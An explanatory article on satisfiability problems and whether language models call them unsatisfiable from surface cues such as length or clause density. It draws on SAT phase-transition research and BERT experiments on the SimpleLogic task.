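# Language models that call constraint problems unsatisfiable from surface cues

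## Satisfiability problems and the shortcut in question

Solving a satisfiability problem means determining whether any combination of yes-or-no choices meets every constraint on a list. Many problems in planning and scheduling reduce to this form. No known method solves every large case quickly, and computer scientists treat satisfiability as the standard example of a hard problem. In recent years researchers have also used it to test whether language models reason, and some of them suspect that a model may take a shortcut by answering "no solution" because the problem is long or looks complicated, without searching for one. This is hard to check because long random problems usually have no solution, so a model that guesses often gets the same mark as one that proves its answer.

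### A menu written as a formula

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) gave language models satisfiability problems phrased as food orders. In their example, six people share an order chosen from five dishes. Each person accepts the order if it includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one dish they dislike. The task is to find an order that all six accept, or to report that none exists.

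| Person | Likes | Dislikes | As a clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay | nachos, ratatouille | pie | n ∨ r ∨ ¬p |
| Ada | pie | burger, ravioli | p ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬v |
| Zoe | ravioli | pie, burger | v ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬b |
| Arun | ratatouille | pie, nachos | r ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬n |
| Ula | ratatouille | ravioli, nachos | r ∨ ¬v ∨ ¬n |
| Ying | nachos, ratatouille | burger | n ∨ r ∨ ¬b |

The last column puts the same preferences into logic. Each dish becomes a variable that is true if the group orders it: n for nachos, r for ratatouille, p for pie, b for burger and v for ravioli. The sign ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", so Jay's entry reads "nachos, or ratatouille, or no pie". Each entry is a clause, and the formula requires every clause to be true. Formulas whose clauses all have three parts belong to the class 3-SAT.

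An assignment gives every variable a value, true or false. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. An assignment that makes every clause true is called a witness. The menu puzzle is easy because all six people accept any order that includes the ratatouille and leaves out the burger, whatever the group decides about the other three dishes. Of the 32 possible orders, 16 work.

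Hazra and colleagues posed their problems in two versions. The decision version requires only a yes or no. In the search version, a model that answers yes must also give a satisfying assignment. Neither version requires the model to justify a no.

### Why the two verdicts need different work

Anyone can check a witness by substituting its values into the formula and seeing whether every clause is true, which *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) describes as usually trivial. The verdict "unsatisfiable" can't be checked this way because it is a claim about every assignment. It is supported instead by a refutation, a chain of steps proving that no assignment satisfies the formula.

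A refutation can be very short. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives the example of four clauses on two variables: x ∨ y, x ∨ ¬y, ¬x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ ¬y. If x is false, x ∨ y forces y to be true, and x ∨ ¬y fails. If x is true, ¬x ∨ y forces y to be true, and ¬x ∨ ¬y fails. These two steps rule out all four assignments, and a reader can verify each step without searching.

Refutations can also be enormous. One well-known problem is whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts that a valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The witness for 7,824, a list of colours, fits into less than a kilobyte. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann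 and Marek (2016) needed about two days on 800 processor cores to refute the 7,825 case, and their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

Better methods probably won't close this gap. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) states that a proof system with short, quickly checkable proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas exists if and only if unsatisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs. Most complexity theorists expect that unsatisfiability is not in NP.

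### Backtracking search

The usual way to reach either verdict is backtracking search. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, describe the classic version, called DPLL after its inventors' initials. Most modern solvers (programs built for satisfiability problems) descend from it. The search picks a variable, guesses a value and simplifies the formula by removing clauses that have become true and deleting false parts from the remaining clauses. When a clause has only one part left, that part has to be true, so the search fills in the value without guessing, a step called unit propagation. When a clause has no parts left, the current guesses cannot work, so the search goes back to an earlier guess and tries the other value.

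Take three variables and these seven clauses:

x ∨ y ∨ ¬z,  x ∨ ¬y ∨ z,  x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z,  ¬x ∨ y ∨ z,  ¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z,  ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z,  ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z

1. Guess that x is true. Three clauses drop out, and the other four shrink to y ∨ z, y ∨ ¬z, ¬y ∨ z and ¬y ∨ ¬z. If y is true, the last two force z to be both true and false. If y is false, the first two do the same. Both branches are dead, so x cannot be true.
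2. Set x to false. Now y ∨ ¬z, ¬y ∨ z and ¬y ∨ ¬z remain. Guess that y is true, and z again has to be both true and false.
3. Set y to false. The clause y ∨ ¬z forces z to be false, and every clause holds. The witness is "all three false".

The witness lay in the last of four branches. Adding the one clause missing from the set, x ∨ y ∨ z, makes that branch fail too, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable, and the finished tree of four dead ends is its refutation. The first three branches of the search are the same with or without the added clause. Someone who stopped after them would have seen three contradictions and no solution in both cases, and would have had no grounds for calling either formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

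Local search looks for a witness by starting from a random assignment and changing one value at a time to repair broken clauses. Cook and Mitchell note that such methods often beat backtracking on satisfiable formulas but cannot prove a formula unsatisfiable, however long they run. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the 2024 study, reports that language models approached the menu puzzles mainly by trial and error. Trial and error can likewise find a solution, but it cannot show that none exists unless it covers every case.

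### Density and the threshold

Most of the tests use random formulas. A program makes each formula by drawing three variables per clause and negating each variable with probability one half. The main parameter is the clause density α, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. The menu puzzle, with six clauses and five variables, has α = 1.2.

Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so solutions thin out as clauses accumulate. Large random formulas switch abruptly from nearly all satisfiable to nearly all unsatisfiable as their density passes a certain value, called the satisfiability threshold. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina conjecture in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method* that this threshold is about 4.267 for 3-SAT, based on a heuristic method from statistical physics. Lundow (2017) concluded in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random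 3-SAT*, using large simulations, that the true value is at most 4.262, given an assumption about how the curves behave. The discrepancy doesn't matter for language models. Hazra and colleagues used formulas with at most ten variables, and at that size the change is gradual over a wide range of densities.

Solver effort follows a different curve, rising and then falling as density increases. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) ran a version of DPLL on random formulas and found this pattern, now called easy-hard-easy. The solver finished almost at once below a density of about 3 and needed only moderately more work above about 6. In between, the effort climbed steeply to a peak near the density at which half the formulas are satisfiable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) shows the same pattern for a more recent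 solver on formulas with 75 variables.

The two easy regions are easy for different reasons. At low density, the search follows a single branch to a solution, as *Trajectories in phase diagrams, growth processes and computational complexity* describes. Above the threshold, there is almost never a solution, but the solver must still backtrack a good deal to prove the clauses incompatible. *Analysis of the computational complexity of solving random satisfiability problems* points out that effort on the dense side still grows exponentially with the number of variables, though more slowly than near the threshold. Cook and Mitchell cite measurements in which the work doubled with roughly every 20 extra variables near the threshold and roughly every 68 at higher densities. A guess of "unsatisfiable" on a large, dense random formula is therefore almost certain to be right, even though the proof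 is long.

"Over-constrained" here describes a formula whose density lies above the threshold, where most random formulas are unsatisfiable but some are not. Much of the constraint literature uses the word for a problem that has no solution. *Current Approaches for Solving Over-Constrained Problems* (Meseguer, Bouhmala and colleagues, 2003) defines it that way, as does *Guide to Constraint Programming* (Barták, 1998). Barták's example is choosing a shirt, shoes and trousers. The only permitted match of shirt and shoes is white with cordovans, but cordovans require grey trousers and grey trousers require a red shirt, so no outfit meets every constraint. "Over-constrained, therefore unsolvable" is true by definition in that sense, but only a likely inference in the sense used here.

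### The charge

In 2024, Hazra and colleagues suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4 may call a problem unsatisfiable because the prompt contains many tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text). They added that this shortcut often gives the right answer on over-constrained formulas. The 2025 version extends the suggestion to language models in general, except DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that attempted every problem. Both versions are tentative on this point and base it on reading model outputs. Neither study varied prompt length while holding everything else fixed.

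The charge contains two separate claims:

- The verdict depends on a surface cue, meaning a feature that is readable without solving the problem, such as prompt length, clause count or density. If so, making a problem longer without changing whether it has a solution should make the model answer "unsatisfiable" more often.
- The verdict does not depend on a search. If so, changing whether the problem has a solution, while leaving its surface almost untouched, should leave the verdict where it was. The eight-clause formula above allows such a change: turn the final x ∨ y ∨ z into x ∨ y ∨ ¬z, and the formula becomes satisfiable at exactly the same length.

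Evidence that a model doesn't search is not evidence that it relies on surface cues, or vice versa. A model that answered "unsatisfiable" to everything would be using neither search nor cues, while another might search for a while and answer from the problem's appearance once the search stalls. A correlation between length and verdict establishes very little, because a perfect solver would also say "unsatisfiable" mostly to long random formulas, most of which are unsatisfiable.

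Zhang and colleagues point out that people already bring scheduling, packing, robot movement and network configuration problems to language models, because describing constraints in plain language is much less work than encoding them for a solver. Users can check a wrong solution against the constraints, but a false claim of impossibility usually comes with nothing to check. A user who believes it gives up a requirement that could have been met, or stops looking for a timetable that exists.

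### Other explanations for a wrong "no"

A model can call a solvable problem impossible because it stopped searching too early, without using a shortcut of this kind. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 builds a recognisable search tree and backtracks when it meets a contradiction, but often ends with parts of the tree unexplored. In one case it declared a satisfiable ten-variable formula unsatisfiable after a long and mostly orderly search. This makes the shortcut harder to test for, because larger problems tend to have larger trees, so unfinished searches could also produce more false impossibility claims as problems grow.

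The model may also have misread the constraints. R1 sometimes overlooked a clause, considering 47 out of 48, and sometimes kept using a variable's value after backtracking had cleared it. A leftover value can create a false contradiction and lead the model to wrongly call a formula unsatisfiable. Overlooking a clause cannot by itself make a satisfiable formula appear unsatisfiable, because it can only make the formula easier to satisfy.

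The answer format may also explain why models appear to call problems unsatisfiable. When Hazra and colleagues presented formulas as lists of numbers, they told the model to output an empty dictionary (a data structure with no entries) if no satisfying assignment existed, and gave it no way to answer "undecided". A model that gives up can therefore return the same output as one that asserts impossibility. The transcript cited as evidence of the shortcut ends in an empty dictionary.

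Finally, a model may have an answer bias, a tendency to favour one verdict whatever the problem. A bias towards "unsatisfiable" would produce false impossibility claims on short and long problems alike, and the model would score well on dense random formulas without solving them. However, most of the twelve models that Zhang and colleagues tested lean the other way and keep answering "satisfiable" at densities where almost every formula is unsatisfiable.

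## What the length of a problem reveals about whether it can be solved

Adding a clause to a formula can remove solutions but never create one. If a seventh person joined the menu puzzle, they might reject some of the 16 orders that suit the other six, but they could not make an order acceptable to someone who had already refused it. So when a program builds a random formula clause by clause, the formula stays unsatisfiable once it has lost its last solution. The more clauses the program has added, the more likely the formula is to be unsatisfiable.

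Adding variables without adding clauses makes a random formula more likely to have a solution, because each new variable doubles the number of possible assignments. Almost every random formula with 50 variables and 150 clauses has a solution, while almost none with 10 variables and 80 clauses does, even though the 50-variable formulas are nearly twice as long. Length is therefore a good cue only among formulas with the same number of variables. When that number varies, a model would do better with the clause density, which requires counting both variables and clauses.

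### The expected number of solutions

A short calculation shows how fast solutions disappear. Take a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m independently drawn clauses.

1. Fix one assignment. A random clause fails under it only if all three parts are false, which happens with probability 1/8. The clause holds with probability 7/8.
2. The clauses are independent, so the assignment satisfies all m of them with probability (7/8)^m.
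3. There are 2^n assignments, and averages add up, so the expected number of solutions is 2^n(7/8)^m.

*The satisfiability constraint gap* (Gent and Walsh, 1996) gives a general formula for the expected number of solutions that also covers clauses with more or fewer than three literals. For a formula the size of the menu puzzle, with five variables and six clauses, the expected number is 14.4, close to the puzzle's actual 16. For 10 variables and 49 clauses, the size of one formula in the published transcripts, the expected number is 1,024 × (7/8)^49, or about 1.5.

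Although the average is 1.5 solutions, many formulas have none and others have several. The share of satisfiable formulas can't exceed the average number of solutions, because every satisfiable formula has at least one. The average falls below 1 at a density of about 5.19. At a density of 8, at most 2.4% of formulas with ten variables are satisfiable, and fewer than one in 10^16 with 100 variables. A proof therefore supports guessing "unsatisfiable" from length at these densities, although the proof is about the whole population of random formulas.

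Many formulas can have no solution even when the average number of solutions is high. With 100 variables and 429 clauses, the average is about 170,000, yet roughly half of such formulas have no solution. A formula with one solution tends to have many. If an assignment works and some variable makes no difference to any clause under it, flipping that variable gives another solution, and a handful of such variables gives dozens. A minority of formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pulls the average up.

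### Small formulas cross over later

The satisfiability threshold of about 4.267 describes formulas with very many variables. For smaller formulas, the useful figure is the crossover point, the number of clauses at which half of the random formulas are satisfiable. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, located it for sizes from 20 to 300 variables, solving 10,000 random formulas for most of their data points. They summarised the results in a formula:

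c = 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3)

Here c is the number of clauses at the crossover and n is the number of variables. The table compares the formula with their measurements. The three-variable case needs no measurement because it can be calculated directly.

| Variables | Clauses at crossover | Density at crossover | Clauses by the formula | Expected solutions at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 6.3 | 41 | 0.6 |
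| 20 | 92 | 4.6 | 93 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 176 | 4.4 | 175 | 68 |
| 100 | 429 | 4.29 | 429 | 170,000 |
| 200 | 853 | 4.27 | 853 | 55 billion |

Small formulas thus stay satisfiable at densities where large ones do not, and their satisfiable share falls more gradually as density rises. At 20 variables, going from 88 to 97 clauses raised the density by 0.45 and lowered the satisfiable share from 60% to 36%. At 200 variables, going from 850 to 859 clauses raised the density by only 0.045 but lowered the share from 55% to 41%.

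Hazra and colleagues used problems with 3 to 10 variables, fewer than Crawford and Auton measured. At 10 variables, Crawford and Auton's formula puts the crossover at 55 clauses, while multiplying 10 by the large-problem threshold gives only 43. The figure of 55 is probably too high, because the formula gives far too many clauses at three variables. Crawford and Auton had also tried a straight line, 4.24n + 5.55, but dropped it because its small errors followed a pattern. That line gives 18 clauses at three variables, almost the true value, and 48 at 10. Gent and Walsh found a scaling rule that fits random 3-SAT from 10 to 70 variables, and applying it to the measured crossover at 40 variables also gives 48 at 10. Mu and Hoos (2015), in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, refined Crawford and Auton's formula because it runs slightly low for large n.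 Their version gives 52 at 10 variables, although they too fitted it to much larger problems.

The crossover for ten variables lies between 48 and 55 clauses, more likely near the lower end. A random formula with 10 variables and 49 clauses has a density of 4.9, well above the textbook threshold, but still has a roughly even chance of having a solution. A model that applied the threshold to ten-variable formulas would answer "unsatisfiable" from 43 clauses upwards, and would be wrong more often than right until the count reached the high forties.

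A three-variable formula can contain only eight different clauses, one for each pattern of negations, and it is unsatisfiable only if all eight appear. Hazra and colleagues sampled clauses with replacement, so clauses could repeat, and their set includes formulas with 3 variables and 33 clauses, a density of 11. Such a formula has about a 9.5% chance of missing at least one of the eight clauses, which makes it satisfiable. At the same density, ten-variable formulas have 110 clauses, and fewer than one in 2,000 is satisfiable.

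Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas in this dataset overlap widely in clause count and density. The satisfiable ones have up to 90 clauses and densities as high as 11, while the unsatisfiable ones have as few as 9 clauses and densities as low as 2.6. Clause count and density would still be enough to classify most of the formulas correctly.

### How far length can mislead

The number of clauses in an individual formula is almost no guide to whether it can be satisfied. Ten variables form 120 groups of three, and each group allows eight clauses, which makes 960 possible clauses. Any assignment, such as "all true", breaks exactly one clause in each group and satisfies the other seven, so it satisfies 840 clauses at once. A formula containing all 840 is therefore satisfiable, even though its density of 84 clauses per variable is about twenty times the threshold.

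That formula has exactly one solution, the chosen assignment. Any other assignment differs from it in at least one variable. In any group containing that variable, the other assignment breaks one clause. The chosen assignment satisfies that clause, so the clause is in the formula and the other assignment fails. Adding any of the 120 remaining clauses rules out the chosen assignment too, so a satisfiable formula can have at most 840 different clauses.

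The unsatisfiable eight-clause formula from the backtracking example is at the other end. It contains every sign pattern on three variables. No shorter 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable, because each clause rules out one eighth of the assignments, so seven clauses rule out at most seven eighths. Any larger formula that contains these eight clauses is also unsatisfiable. Adding 997 variables and 992 easily satisfied clauses lowers the density to 1, at which almost every large random formula is satisfiable.

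For formulas with ten variables and distinct clauses, the number of clauses determines satisfiability only when it is below 8 or above 840. At every length from 8 to 840 clauses, some formulas are satisfiable and others aren't.

Random generators almost never produce either extreme, but they do produce milder versions of the short one. Gent and Walsh studied unsatisfiable formulas in the sparse region, where most formulas have solutions. They used a random model with clauses of varying length, averaging about three parts, and generated 100,000 formulas of 100 variables at each density. To find the cause of a contradiction, they deleted each clause in turn and put it back only if its removal made the formula satisfiable. This left a core, a set of clauses that is unsatisfiable but becomes satisfiable if any one clause is removed. In the hardest sparse cases, the core was typically small, involved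 few variables and was the only one in the formula.

Such a formula has a short refutation, but a solver has to find the core among unrelated clauses. The basic backtracking program that Gent and Walsh used mostly branched on irrelevant variables. Its worst case, at a density of 2.9, took 185,902 branches. At 3.9, where the typical formula was hardest, the median was 9 branches and the worst case was 10,959.

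These cases are much rarer in pure 3-SAT. Gent and Walsh needed a sample of 100,000 formulas to find any, where 1,000 had been enough in the mixed model. They attribute this to the lack of two-part clauses, which make small cores easy to form. Crawford and Auton ran a million 200-variable 3-SAT formulas at each of several densities from 1.8 to 3.0 and found no hard ones. They think most of the difference comes from their solver's better choice of branching variables. The two results differ on how hard sparse formulas are for a good solver, but a sparse formula can still contain a contradiction that neither its length nor its density reveals, and a model relying on those cues would call it satisfiable.

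### Problems that people pose

Crawford and Auton proposed the clause count as a predictor of satisfiability for random problems, and warned in the same passage against using it on anything else. They wrote that other sources of problems, such as scheduling, probably have their own crossover points, but that these are likely to bear little or no relation to the one for random 3-SAT.

Even a small change to a random generator can move the crossover. In one family that Gent and Walsh tested, a third of the clauses have two parts and the rest have four. A clause in this family rules out one assignment in eight on average, as in 3-SAT, so the expected number of solutions is the same for any given numbers of variables and clauses. Yet large formulas cross over at about 2.74 clauses per variable. At 3.5 clauses per variable, a large formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable in this family but almost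 certainly satisfiable in 3-SAT. *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems* (2013) likewise reports that formulas drawn from more realistic distributions cross over at lower densities than uniform random ones.

Problems designed to have a solution depart from the random pattern in the other direction. A puzzle setter usually works backwards from a finished grid to the clues, and a school that revises last year's timetable starts with one that worked. The constraints added this way all fit at least one arrangement, so the problem stays solvable however many there are.

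Sudoku, which Zhang and colleagues list among the problems that can be written as satisfiability, shows how large the gap can be. One simple encoding uses 729 variables, one for each combination of cell and digit:

- 81 clauses say that each cell holds at least one digit.
- 2,916 clauses say that no digit appears twice in a row. There are 81 combinations of row and digit, and each needs 36 clauses, one for every pair of cells.
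- Another 2,916 clauses do the same for columns, and 2,916 more for the three-by-three boxes.

The total is 8,829 clauses, or about 12 per variable, before any clues. Most of these clauses have two parts, so each rules out a quarter of all assignments. A random formula with the same mix of clauses would have 10^(−874) solutions on average. But an empty Sudoku grid has a vast number of solutions, and a properly made puzzle has exactly one.

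Length is often a poor guide to whether a real problem can be solved. Three classes that need the same two rooms at the same hour make a timetable impossible whether the school has 20 other classes or 2,000. Gent and Walsh note that scheduling problems often translate into formulas with many two-part clauses, which made small hidden cores more common in their experiments.

### Planted solutions

Researchers imitate designed problems by planting a solution. A program first picks an assignment, then draws only clauses that the assignment satisfies, so the formula is satisfiable at any density. Drawing every permitted clause produces the 840-clause formula.

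Planting a solution biases the signs of the variables toward that solution. If the planted assignment makes all three variables in a group true, it permits seven clauses on that group, all except the one that negates every variable. Each variable appears without negation in four of the seven and with negation in three. Across the formula, each variable therefore tends to appear more often with the sign that matches the planted solution, in a ratio of 4 to 3. In the 840-clause formula, the count is exactly 144 to 108 for every variable, so setting each variable to its majority sign solves the formula without any search. With 10 variables and 110 planted clauses, the majority sign is right for about eight variables, leaving about two to correct.

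*Why almost all satisfiable k-CNF formulas are easy* (Coja-Oghlan, Krivelevich and Vilenchik, 2007) uses this trace to prove a result about all satisfiable formulas of a given size, each counted equally. Planted formulas are a slightly different population, because a formula with many solutions can arise from many planted assignments and so comes up too often. The paper shows that the two populations share enough structure for the majority vote to work in both. Above some constant density, the vote agrees with a true solution on all but a small fraction of the variables, and that fraction shrinks exponentially as density rises. An algorithm can then find a full solution in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows only as a power of the formula's size) for all but a vanishing share of satisfiable formulas.

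They also showed that nearly all variables in such formulas are frozen, meaning that they take the same value in every solution, and that the solutions form a single cluster. Near the threshold, by contrast, physicists expect a very large number of clusters that are far apart, and a search that mixes features of different clusters makes no progress.

The result applies only to very large formulas with a high density. According to *Super Strong ETH is False for Random k-SAT* (2018), which studies how fast algorithms can solve random formulas, the proof requires a density of more than 4^k/k for clauses with k parts. For 3-SAT that is about 21, nearly twice the highest density that Hazra and colleagues used, so the result does not cover formulas just above the threshold.

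When a very dense formula is satisfiable, counting signs and making a few repairs will usually find a solution. This makes false claims of impossibility harder to excuse on such formulas, even though their length points most strongly to "no". Sign counts also complicate testing. If all the satisfiable formulas in a test contain planted solutions and all the unsatisfiable ones are purely random, a model could tell them apart by sign balance without solving any of them.

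### Cues that survive at a fixed density

An obvious way to keep length from giving away the answer is to use the same number of variables and clauses in every formula, chosen so that half of the formulas are satisfiable. A guesser that uses only length and density is then right 50% of the time, but one that uses other features still does better.

Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, generated 1,000 random 3-SAT formulas at each of 21 sizes from 100 to 600 variables. They used Crawford and Auton's equation to place the formulas at the crossover, where about half are satisfiable. They computed 61 features of each formula, leaving out any that could solve it outright. A decision forest, which takes a majority vote among many simple trees of yes-or-no rules, then predicted whether each formula was satisfiable. Its accuracy was mostly between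 70% and 75% and stayed near that level as the formulas grew, even though the median solving time at 600 variables was ten hours. The forest wrongly called formulas unsatisfiable about as often as it wrongly called them satisfiable.

Two features provided most of the predictive power. One is sign balance. If variables tend to appear mostly with one sign, the formula is more likely to be satisfiable, because setting a variable to its majority sign satisfies many clauses and makes few harder to satisfy. The other comes from a relaxed version of the problem in which variables can take any value between 0 and 1. If some variables end up close to 0 or 1 and others far from both, the formula is also more likely to be satisfiable. A decision tree that used these two features, had only three outcomes, and was trained only on 100-variable formulas stayed above 65% accuracy at every size.

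Neural networks later improved on this without hand-made features. In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning*, Cameron, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the raw clauses, using sets in which exactly half of the formulas were satisfiable. Two designs averaged about 79% accuracy across sizes from 100 to 600 variables, and accuracy reached 84% at 600. A network trained only on 100-variable formulas scored 81% on 600-variable ones. The networks' running time grows linearly with the formula's length, so they can't be doing the exponential search that complete solvers need at this density.

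Neither study tested a language model, and the formulas were at least ten times larger than those of Hazra and colleagues. A language model could conceivably pick up sign balance from the text, since that takes only counting. It is much less plausible that a model could get the fractional feature from a prompt, because that requires solving an optimisation problem. Still, the results show that a score of 70% or even 80% on a balanced set at a fixed density isn't good evidence of search. They also show that surface cues include more than length, so a model could ignore length completely and still be guessing.

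### When a guess is reasonable

It would be a mistake to ignore a problem's length. Someone who knows that a formula has 10 variables and 110 random clauses knows, before reading any of them, that the chance of a solution is below 0.05%. Solver designers also use statistical regularities. Xu and colleagues had earlier used predictions of satisfiability to estimate how long a solver would run, and hoped that their simple rules would suggest new search heuristics. A model with limited time to think might sensibly use length to decide which possibility to pursue first.

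This defence depends on knowing where the problem came from. Nothing in a prompt about dinner orders indicates that a program drew the preferences at random. If a third of the 110-clause problems that reach a model came from people who built them around a solution, at least a third of them are solvable, regardless of how many random formulas of that length are. Length is strong evidence in a benchmark of random formulas, but it may be useless or even misleading on the problems that users bring.

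Whether a formula's length justifies a model's answer depends partly on how the model words it. "Almost certainly unsatisfiable, if these clauses are random" is correct for the 110-clause formula and requires no search. "Unsatisfiable" means that each of the 1,024 assignments breaks at least one clause, which length can't establish for a formula with fewer than 841 different clauses. The classifier of Xu and colleagues marked its predictions as estimates by giving a degree of confidence with each one. Predictions made with near certainty were almost always right, while those on which its trees split evenly were no better than chance. A user who sees such a figure can act sensibly on the guess, for instance by running a solver before giving up a requirement, but a user who is told only "unsatisfiable" has no reason to check.

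## Models trained on logic problems that learn to count rules

Outside researchers rarely know which problems a commercial language model trained on, so they can't tell whether its training data rewarded guessing from a problem's length. They can instead train a small model on problems they generate themselves. This lets them measure how well a cue predicts the answers in the training data, remove the cue, and see whether the model behaves differently.

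Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and reported it in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. (They are a different group from Zhang, Chen and Chen, who tested language models on random formulas.) BERT is tiny by current standards, with about 110 million parameters, and it answers in a single pass without writing out any working.

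### A task that BERT could solve exactly

In the SimpleLogic task, a model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules about someone called Alice. Suppose Alice is frail and the rules are "if frail, then grumpy" and "if grumpy and tired, then rude". The first rule proves that she is grumpy. Nothing proves that she is tired, so the statement "Alice is rude" is unprovable and the correct answer is "false".

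A simple method called forward chaining solves every such problem. It applies each rule whose conditions are all proven, adds the conclusion to the list of proven statements, and repeats until nothing new follows. It requires no guessing or backtracking, which makes SimpleLogic far easier than 3-SAT. The problems use 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four rules per adjective and one to three conditions per rule. Their depth runs from 0 to 6. For a provable query, depth is the number of steps in the shortest proof.

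Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that BERT can represent this method by choosing its parameters by hand:

1. The first layer turns each rule into a vector that holds its conditions, its conclusion and a true-or-false value for each.
2. In every later layer, each condition looks for a matching conclusion elsewhere in the problem and copies its value.
3. The same layer then marks a rule's conclusion as true if all of its conditions are true.

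Each pass through steps 2 and 3 is one round of forward chaining. The standard 12-layer BERT built this way solved every problem up to depth 10. The network is therefore large enough for the task, so a trained BERT that fails on SimpleLogic must fail because of what it learned.

### Accuracy that did not transfer

The researchers generated SimpleLogic problems with two methods. Rule-Priority picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules first, fills them in at random, and then computes whether the query is provable. Label-Priority first labels each adjective true or false, then draws rules and facts consistent with those labels. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Drawing uniformly from all possible problems would have given almost no variation in size, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum 30 adjectives and 120 rules.

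They trained one BERT on each kind of data and a third on a mixture. For each method, they used 560,000 problems, spread evenly over the seven depths and split into training, validation and test sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
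| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered Label-Priority | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

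Each model did almost perfectly on problems like those it had trained on and much worse on the other kind. Training on both kinds helped only until the researchers changed Label-Priority slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs. Accuracy at depth 6 then fell to 55.2%, little better than chance.

Forward chaining works equally well on all of these sets, so none of the models had learned it. A model that chained rules correctly but had too few layers for deeper problems would get steadily less accurate with depth, but the Label-Priority model's accuracy on Rule-Priority problems is lowest at depth 2 and then rises.

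Near-perfect scores on familiar data are weaker evidence of a correct method than they seem. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Statistical Learning* with two rules for comparing binary numbers, "left is greater than right" and "left is greater than or equal to right". The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one in a million random pairs of 20-digit binary numbers, so a model that had learned the wrong rule would pass almost any random test.

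### The rule-count cue

In the Rule-Priority data, the number of rules helps predict the answer. The query is provable in 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of those with 80. For problems with more than 40 rules, always answering "true" is correct more than half the time.

As with clauses in a random formula, adding rules can change the answer in only one direction, here from "false" to "true", because a new rule can't undo a proof. Adding "if frail, then tired" to the example about Alice makes "rude" provable. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the share of "true" answers rises with the number of rules in both the Label-Priority data and uniformly drawn problems, but along different curves. A model that has learned how strongly the rule count predicts "true" in one set will misjudge it in another.

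More rules favour "true" in SimpleLogic, and more clauses favour "no solution" in 3-SAT. These answers look like opposites but mean the same thing logically. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) explain in *Natural Language Satisfiability* that a conclusion follows from a set of statements exactly when adding its negation makes the set unsatisfiable. Each SimpleLogic rule is also a clause, so "if grumpy and tired, then rude" can be written as "not grumpy, or not tired, or rude". "Rude" is provable if the facts, the rules and "Alice is not rude" can't all be true together. A model that leans towards "true" on long SimpleLogic problems is therefore making the same logical mistake as one that calls long formulas unsatisfiable.

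### Balancing the rule count

To test whether BERT used this cue, the researchers built a version of the Rule-Priority data in which half of the problems at each rule count were provable. They generated about ten times as many problems as they needed and discarded the surplus, keeping the overall spread of rule counts unchanged. They did this for counts up to 80, which cover 90% of the problems. These are the results at depth 6, in percent:

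| Training data | Tested on Rule-Priority | Tested on balanced Rule-Priority | Tested on Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced Rule-Priority | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

The original model lost 7.2 points when the rule count stopped predicting the answer. The model trained on balanced data also did 2.6 points worse on the balanced test, which suggests that the balanced problems are somewhat harder. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that only reliance on the rule count can explain the loss. The remaining 4.6 points are better evidence of that reliance. At depths 0 and 1, the original model lost less than one point.

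BERT thus used the rule count, but it did much more than count rules. Balancing also raised accuracy on Label-Priority problems by about 11 points at depth 6, but that accuracy was still nearly 30 points below the model's score on Rule-Priority problems. Most of the failure to transfer must have other causes, which may include other cues.

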